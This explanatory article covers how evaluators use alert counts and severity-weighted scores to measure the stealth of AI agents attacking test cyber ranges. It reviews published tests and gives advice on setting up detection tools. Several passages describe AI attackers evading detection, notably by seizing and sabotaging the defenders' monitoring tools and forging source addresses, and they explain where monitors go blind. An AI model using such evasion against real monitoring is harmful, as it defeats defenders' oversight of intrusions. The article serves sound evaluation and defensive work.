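# Alert counts and severity-weighted alert scores as measures of stealth in AI intrusion tests

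## What alerts are and why evaluators count them

After an AI agent attacks a network in a test, evaluators compute an alert score from the alerts raised by the network's monitoring tools. They read a lower score as a stealthier attack. The tests take place on a cyber range, a closed network that imitates that of a company or public body. The agent is usually a language model with tools for running commands, and its task may be to reach a certain server or copy a certain file. Evaluators measure stealth separately from whether the agent succeeds. Stealth matters because a security team that spots an intruder early can lock accounts and disconnect machines before the intruder does much damage.

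Alert scores borrow equipment that companies already run, and the easiest way to learn the vocabulary is to follow one action through that equipment.

### From a failed login to an incident

In a constructed example, an agent controls a workstation, WS-07, and uses it to try passwords against the local accounts of a file server, FS-02. It makes 150 attempts a minute for three full clock minutes, and every attempt fails.

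Each attempt leaves an event, which is a single recorded occurrence on a host or network. Most events are benign. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists login attempts alongside the installation of software updates. On FS-02, Windows records every failed login as event 4625. According to Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on*, the record contains the account name, the address the attempt came from, the type of login and a code for the reason it failed. Three minutes of guessing produce 450 of these records but no alert yet.

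A detection rule is a stored condition that raises an alert when events match it. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, has a rule called *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address*. The rule groups failed network logins by target computer, source address and clock minute, and returns every group with 100 or more failures. It excludes five failure codes that often come from misconfiguration. The constructed attack fills three groups with 150 failures each. If the software raises one alert per group, the 450 events produce three alerts, each with the rule's fixed grade of "medium" and risk score of 47.

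An alert is the record that a tool produces when a detection rule or model fires, whether or not an attack caused it. The three alerts establish only that one address failed to log in to one server at least 100 times in each of three minutes. A program that keeps retrying an expired password could produce the same alerts, and Elastic lists expired service-account passwords among the rule's known causes of false positives. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cyber agency CISA, defines an alert as a notification of a specific attack, which is too strong a definition for measurement.

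An analyst or a tool now has to decide whether the three alerts belong together. A group of alerts treated as one case is called an incident. Standard data formats allow for this grouping. For example, the vendor-neutral alert format documented in Tenzir's *Detection Finding* lets a tool aggregate an alert into a separate "incident finding". Nelson and colleagues define an incident more strictly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks law or security policy. They add that it often takes further analysis to tell whether one has happened. A tool can therefore open an incident when none has occurred by their definition.

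### What each tool records

The rule in the example runs on a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs in one place and runs rules over them. The Australian Signals Directorate's practitioner guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), notes that these systems run queries periodically or on demand, so an alert may come later than the events that triggered it. The SIEM receives the 450 login records from FS-02 if someone has turned on login auditing there and connected the server. It then has the account names and the address of WS-07, but it has no information about which program on WS-07 made the guesses unless WS-07 sends its logs too.

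Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software fills that gap. It runs on each machine and detects, and may block, suspicious activity. On WS-07 it can record that a command shell started a script and that the script opened hundreds of connections to one server. It might also stop the script after forty attempts, before the SIEM rule reaches its threshold. The SIEM then raises no alert, so the successful block lowers the alert count.

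Network detection and response (NDR) tools detect suspicious traffic between machines. Here, the tool records 450 short connections from one address to another. If the traffic is encrypted, it may have only the number, size and timing of the connections, without account names or direct evidence that the logins failed. But an NDR tool can cover a printer or an old server that can't run EDR software.

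Suppose the EDR product also raises one high-severity alert about the script, and the NDR tool raises one low-severity alert about the burst of connections. With the three from the SIEM, that makes five alerts for a single action. The count depends on the detection stack, which is all the monitoring tools, rules and settings in place during a test.

### Severity and fidelity

Severity is a rule author's or vendor's rating of how serious the detected activity *would be*. The author or vendor normally attaches this rating to the rule before any event arrives. For example, according to Emerging Threats' *Signature Metadata*, the network monitor Suricata can copy a rule's tags, including severity, into the record it writes when the rule fires.

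Fidelity is how reliably an alert from a given rule indicates a real attack. Suppose a rule has fired 200 times on a network and attackers caused ten of those alerts. Its fidelity there is 5 per cent. Vendors often use "confidence" for something close to this. The format that Tenzir documents has separate fields for severity and confidence, with confidence meaning the accuracy of the rule. Amazon Web Services defines confidence as the likelihood that a finding correctly identifies the behaviour it was meant to identify. That is slightly different from fidelity, because Elastic's rule may be right every time it reports 100 failed logins and still be a poor guide to whether anyone was attacking.

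An alert can be both severe and unreliable. AWS's example of low confidence is a data-theft detection based on a statistical deviation in network traffic, with no check that any data left. Data theft is among the most serious results of an intrusion, but a new backup job might well produce the same deviation.

A low-severity alert can also be a reliable sign of an intruder. Suppose a decoy server holds nothing, no employee has any reason to contact it, and a rule raises a low-severity alert on every connection to it. A single connection does no harm, but once the administrators have exempted their own inventory scanner, hardly anyone except an intruder will trigger the alert.

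Rule authors sometimes label severity and noise separately. Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success* (2020) detects five failed logins and then a successful one within five seconds. Its severity is "medium", and it has a separate tag, "Noise: High".

### The two basic scores

The simplest alert score is a count:

N = the number of alerts in a run.

The weighted form gives each alert *i* a weight *w(i)*, which may reflect severity, fidelity or both, and adds up the weights:

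S = Σ *w(i)*, summed over all alerts *i* in the run.

If every weight is 1, S equals N. Otherwise, the two measures can give different rankings of which attack was stealthier. In this constructed example, low, medium and high severity alerts have weights of 1, 3 and 10. The password-guessing run has one low, three medium and one high alert, so N = 5 and S = 1 + 9 + 10 = 20. A second run raises only three high alerts, so N = 3 and S = 30. The second run is stealthier by count but less stealthy by weighted score. If the weight for high severity is 4 instead of 10, the same alerts give weighted scores of 14 and 12, and the second run is stealthier by both measures.

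Despite this fragility, evaluators count alerts mostly because the alternatives are slow or expensive. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI institute, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute committed early to automatic tests because evaluators often have only a short time with a new model before its release. Its first tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string and a program checks whether it did. These are easy to grade, but Ghanem complained that they rarely include good defensive monitoring, and said that whether an agent can avoid detection is probably the first thing he would want to check. The institute therefore moved to ranges with realistic defensive tools, where evaluators can measure whether the agent triggers the monitors.

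Alert counts suit that setting because the tools write the alerts anyway, and a script can collect and add them up after each run. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran an automated attacker against an eight-machine lab with a commercial EDR product, and a single attack took roughly one to two hours. A human defence team would have to be present for every run, and by the tenth would know what to expect. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, instead had a panel of three language models grade each agent's transcript on six dimensions, one of which was whether the agent triggered monitoring such as SIEM alerts. Counting alerts requires neither human defenders nor model judges, but it does require suitable tools. Prinos and Brush warn that vendors design the data from commercial EDR products for analysts' daily work, not for scientific benchmarking.

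### From a low score to "stealthy"

The score is interesting because evaluators can use it to infer stealth. If an agent attacked the network and the monitoring tools raised few alerts, defenders would have had little to notice, so the agent was stealthy. This inference has four weaknesses.

A run can produce no alerts because no detection rule covers what the agent did. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 analysis by Virkud and colleagues, who found that rule sets from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic cover only about 48 to 55 per cent of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Even where a rule set covers a technique, it may miss a particular attack that uses it. Missing data has the same effect as a missing rule. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that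 manage accounts) and so has a blind spot on the other two. Elastic notes that Windows sometimes leaves the source address out of its login records, which prevents the password-guessing rule from firing. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a count of zero alone whether the agent never guessed a password or the network had no working rule for password guessing.

**The alert may be a false alarm.** Ordinary activity sets off rules too. Prinos and Brush also cite a four-year study of real security operations centres (SOCs, the teams that review alerts and respond), in which Yang and colleagues found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of them, or about two to thirteen a day, were tied to true attacks. A test range with few or no human users should produce far fewer alerts, but scheduled jobs and broken accounts will still raise some. If a run yields 40 alerts and the same network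 would have produced 35 with no attacker on it (constructed figures again), N mostly measures the network's background activity.

**One action may raise many alerts.** The password guessing raised five, three of them from a single rule whose author happened to choose a 60-second window. With a five-minute window, that rule could have raised one alert for the same 450 failures. With the original window, six minutes of guessing would have raised six alerts, and an analyst would hardly have learned more from the sixth than from the first. Prinos and Brush point out that EDR products also tend to split a multi-step attack into separate alerts for the individual steps.

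An alert may go unread. The Australian Signals Directorate describes "alert fatigue", in which a team facing a mass of false positives misses real attacks or responds late. So an agent can get a high score without any defender responding. But a single alert from the decoy server might lead an analyst to the right machine within minutes, even though that run would score only N = 1.

Missing detection rules make an agent look stealthier than it was, while false alarms and repeated alerts make it look less stealthy. There is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

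Evaluators can fix part of this by working in a sensible order. They first collect the alerts from every tool and save the underlying events. Next they merge alerts that record the same action, both in the attack runs and in quiet runs, which have ordinary activity on the same network but no attacker. They then subtract the alerts expected from quiet runs of the same length, a comparison that is valid only if both sets were merged. They weight the remaining alerts by severity and fidelity. None of these steps corrects for missing rules, so the evaluators then run other rule sets over the saved events and see whether the agents keep their ranking. To check the score against human judgment, they test whether defenders shown the same alerts notice the attack. Finally, they report the score together with the detection stack that produced it, since the score isn't usable without it.

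## What published AI intrusion tests have recorded

Four AI intrusion tests published in 2026 include detailed results on whether the agents broke in but much less on stealth. Two of the tests had nobody to read alerts. A third recorded alert totals for two runs but had no quiet runs for comparison, and the fourth measured how long an AI defender took to notice the attacker.

### Tests with nobody watching

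In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

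This range had no defensive tools or active defenders, although Ghanem had described AISI's move towards ranges with realistic defensive tools in 2025. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. The step count therefore measures only attacking skill. An agent that scanned every machine at full speed would have scored as well as one that made a single careful connection, if both completed the same steps. The scanning agent might even have scored higher, because each run had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and caution tends to use up tokens.

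Nobody can compute an alert score for these ten runs unless the machines kept logs. Even with good logs, the score would describe how the model behaves when it has no reason to avoid detection, which may be very different from its best attempt at stealth. AISI acknowledged this limit, writing that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and that future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

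In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. The agent started on an attack machine with network access but no domain credentials, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to this goal.

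Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

Endpoint protection ran automatically throughout and could block the agents, but it didn't stop either Astra model from reaching the goal. The range had no SOC and no human or AI incident response. GPT-6 Astra's median time to a solution was 42.6 hours, and even a high-severity alert early in that time would not have led anyone to disconnect a machine. Alerts could not end the run, and the agent's only stated objective was to obtain the password hash.

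Help Net Security and Mathur report success rates and costs but no alert counts, so their figures don't show whether the 23 successful runs triggered no alerts or a great many.

A configuration error also makes stealth harder to judge. The range's router let the model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts) without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as unintentionally starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The model could therefore skip break-ins that might have raised alerts. Forged source addresses could also lead an evaluator to assign an alert to the wrong machine. AISI plans to correct the error and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

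Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as writing that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". His remark concerns what the test could measure and does not predict that such a team would catch the model. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters.

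Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection or a security team. An agent that finishes before anyone reads the alerts can outpace a security team even with a high alert score, so an evaluator needs the time of each alert as well as the total. The median times were 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a staffed SOC would have had a good deal of time to act on any alerts that appeared.

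### Alert totals from a defended range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) gave the attacker a different test by adding a second AI agent as a defender, which could read the alerts and act on them. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defending models, alias2-mini. The other was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the attacker in every defended run.

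Their most realistic tests used two commercial training ranges. The Enterprise scenario imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. The Military scenario has about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Both have the same core monitoring tools:

- Wazuh, a SIEM with software on the monitored machines that sends it their logs
- Velociraptor, an endpoint tool with which defenders can inspect machines and run commands on them
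- Elasticsearch, a database that stores the collected records

The defender had full documentation of the network, administrator passwords and access to all of these tools. It started 30 minutes before the attacker. When it found signs of an intrusion, it could block an address, stop a program, change passwords or isolate a machine. An alert could therefore lead the defender to end the attack, although alerts carried no point penalty.

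In the Military run with Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker's scans reached the outward-facing mail servers and Wazuh produced 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The defender noticed, blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers, and had contained the attack 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in but took over none of the machines.

The paper reports a total of 6,192 for the Enterprise run with the same defender. This time the defender took about two hours to detect the attacker and never contained it. The attacker got into Wazuh with the default password, which the defender had not changed, and found a newly set administrator password in the commands Wazuh had logged. By the end it controlled six machines and the whole account system.

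These real alert figures for an AI attacker are valuable, but they are hard to use as scores, partly because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give 6,192 as both the number of password guesses over SSH (a protocol for remote logins) and the number of Wazuh alerts. Wazuh may have raised exactly one alert per guess, or the authors may have entered one figure in both places. In the first case, a rule with the same threshold as Elastic's password-guessing rule could have raised at most 61 alerts for the same guesses, about a hundredth as many.

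There is also no baseline run without an attacker. Both ranges contained traces of earlier simulated intrusions, including malware, and the defender spent its first half hour changing settings on machines that Wazuh was monitoring. Either could have raised alerts without an attacker present. They are very unlikely to have produced 130 alerts a minute, so the attacker probably caused most of the 4,157. The missing baseline would matter much more for an attacker that triggered fewer alerts.

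The totals also cover only the detection phase. In the Military run, the firewalls dropped 757 packets from the attacker after containment, and dropped packets can't cause failed logins on the mail server's login page. A defender who blocks an attacker early can therefore lower the run's total, just as an EDR block can. Evaluators comparing such runs should at least count alerts up to the same point, such as the first block.

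Even with all these problems set aside, the higher alert total did not go with faster detection. The Enterprise run had about 50 per cent more alerts than the Military run, but the same defending model took nearly four times as long to detect the attacker. If the 6,192 Enterprise alerts were spread evenly over those two hours, they arrived at about 52 a minute, compared with 130 in the Military run. The rate of alerts may matter more than the total, but that's only a guess from one run of each kind on different networks.

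Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give detection times but no alert totals for the runs with alias2-mini defending. On the Enterprise network, this defender found suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, without using Wazuh's alerts. They call this ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6's time of two hours is only six times as long. On the Military network, alias2-mini never detected the attacker, because it was watching the internal network while the whole attack took place on the outward-facing part. The attacker still took over no machines, because strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both in place before the defender started, kept it out.

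The authors told the attacking agent to be stealthy but concede that it was noisy. They expect that their results overstate how well the defenders would do against a quieter attacker, which seems right. The alert totals come from one attacking model with one set of instructions, so they are limited evidence about AI agents in general and can't be used to rank agents by stealth.

### Time to detection in 20 runs

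*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026), which has some of the same authors, used the same two ranges and measured stealth along with two other things. It instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups of the kind the security industry calls advanced persistent threats (APTs). Each imitation attacked each range twice, once against each defending model, for 20 runs in total. The attacker had about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

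Balassone and colleagues recorded the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection, and what triggered that detection, rather than the number of alerts. Their approximate times follow. "Never" means the defender did not detect the attacker, and a dash marks any other case in which they gave no time.

| Imitated group | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
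|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 8 min | 90 min | – |
| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 35 min | 35 min | 16 min |
| APT41 | 21 min | Never | 23 min | Never |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 h | 10 min | – |
| Lazarus Group | Never | Never | 14 min | – |

The paper reports three undetected attackers in its text but four in its table. The three dashes in the table stand for a crashed console, a defender session that ended before the attacker broke through, and a stalemate.

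Among the 13 runs with a detection time, the median is 30 minutes. That figure leaves out the four "never" runs, in which the attacker did best at staying unnoticed. If those four count as longer than any measured time, the median of all 17 runs is 35 minutes. The difference is small here, but if an evaluator averaged only the successful detections, an agent that escaped detection in half its runs could look no stealthier than one that defenders always caught.

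The triggers were mostly network scanning and failed password guesses. Wazuh alerts appear repeatedly in the list, sometimes with their severity level, and a few entries cite a monitoring script or traffic analysis instead. These triggers fit the earlier paper's description of a noisy attacker. A stack with weak rules for scanning and password guessing could therefore have detected the same attacks much later.

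It is a little unclear what the times measure, because the first detection could be an alert, a log entry or an action by the defender. For example, if Wazuh raised an alert three minutes into an attack and the defending agent read it at 40 minutes, the time to detection would be three minutes if the alert counts and 40 if the reading counts. The three-minute figure depends on the attacking agent and the detection rules, while the 40-minute figure also depends on how attentive the defender was. The "never" entries suggest that Balassone and colleagues often counted detection from when the defender noticed the alert.

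In the clearest case, the attacker imitated APT41 on the Military network and made more than 80,000 password guesses, but the defender, alias2-mini, never detected it. No attack in the study was stealthier by time to detection. Yet this one was probably among the least stealthy by number of failed logins, and also by number of alerts if Wazuh's rules covered the machines under attack. A test that records only the defender's reaction would have counted the defender's failure as stealth by the attacker.

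A defender can also stop operating altogether. In the APT41 run on the Enterprise network with alias2-mini defending, the attacker took over the defender's machine. In the APT44 run, the same defending model locked itself out while tightening login settings. After a failure like these, an evaluator can't use the defender's silence to judge how quiet the attacker is.

The data are too thin to rank the five imitations by stealth or to show whether stealthier groups produced stealthier imitations. The authors describe APT29 as "ultra-stealthy" and APT28 as aggressive. On the Enterprise network, the APT29 imitation lasted longer before detection than the APT28 imitation, at 121 minutes to 30 against one defender and 35 to 8 against the other. On the Military network, however, Opus 4.6 detected the APT29 imitation after 35 minutes and the APT28 imitation after 90. Each time in the table comes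 from a single run, and times for the same imitation could differ by more than an hour between defenders.

The times are also less reliable than measurements taken directly from a log. After each run, Balassone and colleagues prompted the same language model to write a timeline from both agents' records, and a human supervisor checked it against the raw logs. A script that reads alert timestamps would be easier to repeat.

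### Detection and the outcome of the attack

Detection time had little to do with which side won. The attackers compromised the Enterprise network in all ten runs, taking between two and twelve machines, while all ten runs on the Military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. In the run with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the attacker still took all twelve machines it found. The Lazarus imitation took over the whole Enterprise account system in 84 minutes without Opus 4.6 detecting it. On the Military network, the defender lost no machines in runs where detection took anywhere from 10 to 90 minutes.

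Balassone and colleagues attribute the split mainly to the Military network's segmentation. On the Enterprise network, the defender's most useful action was changing factory passwords before the attack. So an evaluator can't infer stealth from success in these tests, or failure from many alerts.

The two papers also disagree on how much the earlier defenders had helped. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that defenders reduced attacker success *to* 0–55 per cent, but Balassone and colleagues write that defenders reduced it *by* 0–55 per cent. "To" must be the intended word, since several defences in the earlier paper left the attacker with nothing, a 100 per cent reduction. The 55 appears to come from the Enterprise run with Opus 4.6 defending, in which the attacker took six machines instead of the eleven it took with no defender.

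Yet the first paper's own results contradict the upper limit of 55 per cent. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines it discovered on the Enterprise network, or 85 per cent, as many as with no defender. In a separate test on a 30-machine network, the attacker captured 21 of 30 hidden flags against a single defender placed on one employee's machine, compared with 20 with no defence. A defender's presence in a range therefore doesn't establish that the agent faced serious opposition.

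### When the attacker controls the monitoring

In eight of the ten Enterprise runs in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker used default passwords to take control of Velociraptor, the defenders' endpoint tool. It could then run commands on the monitored machines through traffic that looks like ordinary administration. Balassone and colleagues regard this as a form of stealth that emerged without instruction, since none of the five group profiles included it, and they note that network-level detection misses it.

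The paper's list of techniques includes sabotage of the monitoring software in at least two Enterprise runs, one against each defending model. Such sabotage makes an alert score hard to interpret. Alerts may become rarer afterwards because the agent is doing less, because its actions look legitimate, or because it has altered the tool that counts alerts. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need more than the total: a record of when the agent gained control of each tool, and copies of the alerts and events on a machine the agent could not reach.

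## Setting up the detection stack and collecting alerts

Two attack runs can produce different alert counts because the agents behaved differently or because the monitoring tools did. Evaluators can attribute the difference to stealth only if they have ruled out the tools as the cause. They therefore use the same detection stack for every run, check that it works, reset it to the same state before each run, and save enough data to trace each alert to a cause.

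### Fixing and testing the stack

Evaluators first record the version of each tool, every active rule with its threshold and severity, each machine's logging settings, and any exceptions administrators have added. They then turn off automatic updates until the last run ends.

The alerts a detection stack raises depend on its logging settings as well as its rules. For *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues built a small virtual company network called SOCBED and ran the same scripted nine-step attack on it 40 times. Half of the runs used Windows' default logging and half used a recommended, fuller configuration. The tools raised alerts for four of the nine steps in every run with default logging, and for six with fuller logging. The rules for Windows logs relied heavily on Sysmon, an add-on logging program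 from Microsoft, and none fired without it.

This change barely affected the alert total. On one of the two laptops that hosted the network, the average total rose only from about 135 to about 142, because the attack on the web server caused about 124 alerts either way. Recording alerts for each attack step as well as the total is therefore worthwhile.

Uetz and colleagues pinned every software component to a fixed version. That is harder with commercial EDR products, because part of the detection logic runs on the vendor's servers. Microsoft describes its detectors as continuously engineered, with no single fixed release. The response to an attack can change too. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint to automatically isolate compromised devices* covers a feature, then still in testing, that cuts compromised machines off from the network. Evaluators can at least record the dates and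 settings, switch off cloud features where the product allows it, and run one fixed reference attack at the start and end of the test series. If that attack's alerts differ a lot between the two runs, the stack may have changed.

Evaluators next confirm that the sensors and rules work by running harmless scripted actions that a particular rule should detect, such as a set number of failed logins to a test account. For each action, they check that the machine logged the event, that the central server received it, that the rule fired, and that the export contains the alert. A failure at any of these points would later produce the same count of zero alerts. Splunk, which sells SIEM software, also urges companies to test their defences regularly.

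Some gaps in monitoring will remain. In the Swedish range described in *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, every machine but one sent its events to Wazuh. *DeepChronos* (2026), which tests an attack detector on network traffic alone, leaves out several labelled attack phases because they can't be observed in that traffic. Evaluators should list such gaps and report them as "not measured" instead of as zero alerts.

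Every machine stamps events with its own clock. If the file server's clock runs four minutes fast, an alert about a password guess made at 10:00 will show the guess at 10:04. All machines, including the one that logs the agent's commands, need the same time source. SOCBED's automatic self-tests cover time synchronisation, logging and the attacks.

### Clearing what earlier runs left behind

Uetz and colleagues started every run from snapshots (saved copies) of the virtual machines and waited 15 minutes before launching the attack. Restoring a snapshot removes whatever the last attacker left on the machines, but not the records that an EDR vendor keeps on its own servers, and those records can ruin the next run.

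Prinos and Brush found this out in their June 2026 study. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, the automated attacker they used. Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, organised into three domains (groups of accounts and machines under common administration). Microsoft Defender XDR was the EDR. They designed the study to test AI defenders, which changed Defender's settings between attacks. They were not measuring NodeZero's stealth, but anyone who scores an attacker by its alerts will face the same measurement problems.

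In early trials, the alerts from one attack were still open when the next began. They accumulated until Defender rated the machines as high risk, and its Automated Investigation and Response component (AIR) then disrupted later attacks. AIR restricted lab user accounts, isolated machines, and stopped NodeZero's credential theft and movement between machines before either could produce telemetry, so several runs in a row yielded almost no data.

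Anyone looking only at the totals would have thought NodeZero had become stealthier, but Defender was treating the machines as already under attack. The error also depends on the order of the runs. If agent B always follows agent A, A's alerts put B at a disadvantage, so evaluators should vary the order even when they clean up between runs.

Prinos and Brush's clean-up script removes the settings from the last experiment, resolves open alerts and incidents, releases isolated machines and resets risk scores. Someone still has to release restricted user accounts by hand in Defender's web portal. Before the next experiment, seven automatic checks test for problems such as unreachable machines, expired credentials and faulty EDR software. Leftover alerts and raised risk scores only produce a warning, but they should stop the run in a stealth test.

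### Detect-only and blocking mode

Many detection tools can run either in detect-only mode, where they raise alerts but don't interfere, or in blocking mode, where they may also stop a program, restrict an account or isolate a machine. For example, Defender's attack surface reduction (ASR) rules, which target risky program behaviour, can either block an action or just log it.

Blocking makes a test more realistic, because companies use it against real intruders. But an early block can distort a comparison between agents. In a hypothetical example, two agents each trigger one alert every five minutes and need two hours to finish. The EDR product isolates the first agent's machine after 15 minutes, so that run ends with three alerts, while the second agent finishes with 24. By alert count, the first agent looks eight times stealthier, even though the defences stopped it.

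Blocking can also raise the count. If an agent keeps trying to use a restricted account, Defender may record every refusal. One of Prinos and Brush's runs contained 991 such records. No fixed correction can account for both effects.

Detect-only mode suits an alert score better because blocking never ends an attack early. However, some of the alerts come from actions that a blocking product would have prevented, and the agent never runs into the failures that might have made it change its approach. Evaluators who have the resources should run both modes, taking the alert score from the detect-only runs and the success rate and time of first block from the blocking runs. MITRE keeps blocking separate in its product evaluations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that MITRE can mark a detection as "Blocked", or as "Delayed"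 if the alert came significantly late.

Setting every ASR rule to log only does not switch off all blocking, because AIR can still intervene. According to Microsoft, even the "semi" automation level lets Defender disrupt an attack without anyone's approval. Only "no automated response" excludes a group of machines, and Microsoft advises using it for a limited number of devices. Microsoft also cautions that excluding machines affects automated investigation, so a detect-only stack may differ from a customer's in more than blocking. Prinos and Brush kept full automation, the default, for realism. Evaluators can check afterwards whether Defender intervened by looking for the "Attack Disruption" tag on affected incidents and the labels on contained devices and suspended users, which Microsoft describes in *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

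### Waiting for late alerts and exporting the data

Evaluators leave the tools running after the agent's last action because alerts can arrive late. Elastic's *Common rule settings* gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes but searches the last six minutes of data, and the extra minute guards against delays in the schedule.

Suppose a network fault delays a server's logs by 20 minutes. If the rule searches by event time, it looks back only six minutes and never finds those events. Elastic also lets the rule search by arrival time, in which case it finds them and raises the alert about 20 minutes late. Waiting longer before collecting alerts therefore helps only if the rule searches by arrival time.

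The wait before collecting alerts should be at least the longest log delay, plus the interval between rule runs, plus the time a rule takes to finish. With a ten-minute delay, a five-minute interval and one minute of processing, the wait is at least 16 minutes. These figures come from the test actions, and it makes sense to add a margin. Quiet runs need the same wait because ordinary activity keeps raising alerts during it.

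Evaluators should fix the cut-off for collecting alerts before the first run rather than wait for the alerts to stop, because a tool may keep raising them after an attack ends. In *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) collected alerts from three detection tools on eight simulated company networks. In each simulation, one attack was already sending stolen data out through DNS requests, the lookups that turn names into network addresses. One of the tools, AMiner, detects departures from normal activity, and its training data included this theft. When the theft stopped, AMiner flagged the absence of the extra requests as abnormal and raised alerts until the simulation ended.

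They then export the alerts together with the raw telemetry, the events and network records that the rules run on. Without the raw data, nobody can replay the run against another rule set. *The AInception Dataset* is a useful model, with raw host logs, network data and a timeline of the attacker's actions for each run. Defender's search tool goes back only 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity*, so the export shouldn't wait until the end of a long project.

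An export query should also cover more than the record types already seen. During Prinos and Brush's nine days of testing, Defender began writing types of block record that hadn't appeared in their earlier telemetry, and a query limited to the known types would have missed them.

The Swedish range protects its records by keeping every monitoring machine out of the agents' reach. This also prevents the agents from attacking the monitoring tools, which real intruders may do, as the attackers did in Balassone and colleagues' tests. Evaluators can allow such attacks and still protect the records by leaving the tools within reach and continuously copying the records elsewhere.

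Even careful repetition won't give identical alert counts. SOCBED's scripted attack produced slightly different numbers of alerts from run to run. Uetz and colleagues think this was probably because the network monitor Suricata dropped a varying share of packets (up to 0.3 per cent).

### Ceilings on the number of alerts

Some products limit how many alerts a rule can create. Elastic calls this setting "max_signals" and gives its default as 100 alerts each time a rule runs. A separate system-wide limit also applies, and the lower of the two takes effect.

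A cap on alerts per run can reverse a ranking by alert count. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and raises one alert per matching event, up to 100 per run. Agent A causes 90 matching events in each of four intervals and gets 360 alerts. Agent B causes 600 in a single interval and gets 100, so it has the lower count despite causing more matching events.

The simplest remedy is to raise both the rule's own alert limit and the general limit before testing. Elastic's *Endpoint Security*, from an older version of the documentation, describes a rule that passes on alerts from Elastic's EDR software. The rule's limit is 10,000 alerts per run, but the page also mentions a general limit of 1,000, so raising only the rule's limit may have no effect. Evaluators can detect a truncated count by running the rule's condition over the saved telemetry and comparing the number of matches with the number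 of alerts.

Microsoft Defender's search tool limits ASR records to the unique processes (running programs) seen each hour, and gives each record the time of the first occurrence in that hour. If one process triggers a rule at 10:05, 10:20 and 10:50, the evaluator finds a single record, stamped 10:05. AIR's records aren't limited this way, so adding the two kinds together mixes different units.

### Matching alerts to the agent's actions

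To find out which alerts the agent caused, evaluators need a log of its actions that gives the time, machine, account and process for each one. Prinos and Brush combined NodeZero's log with Defender's records and with Windows logs taken directly from the machines. Their software pairs an attack step with a Defender record if both concern the same machine and the times are close enough. It widens the time window to allow for reporting delays and clock drift. One way to write such a test, for an action and an alert on the same machine, is

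−d ≤ t(alert) − t(action) ≤ L + d,

where *L* is the longest expected delay and *d* is the largest expected clock error.

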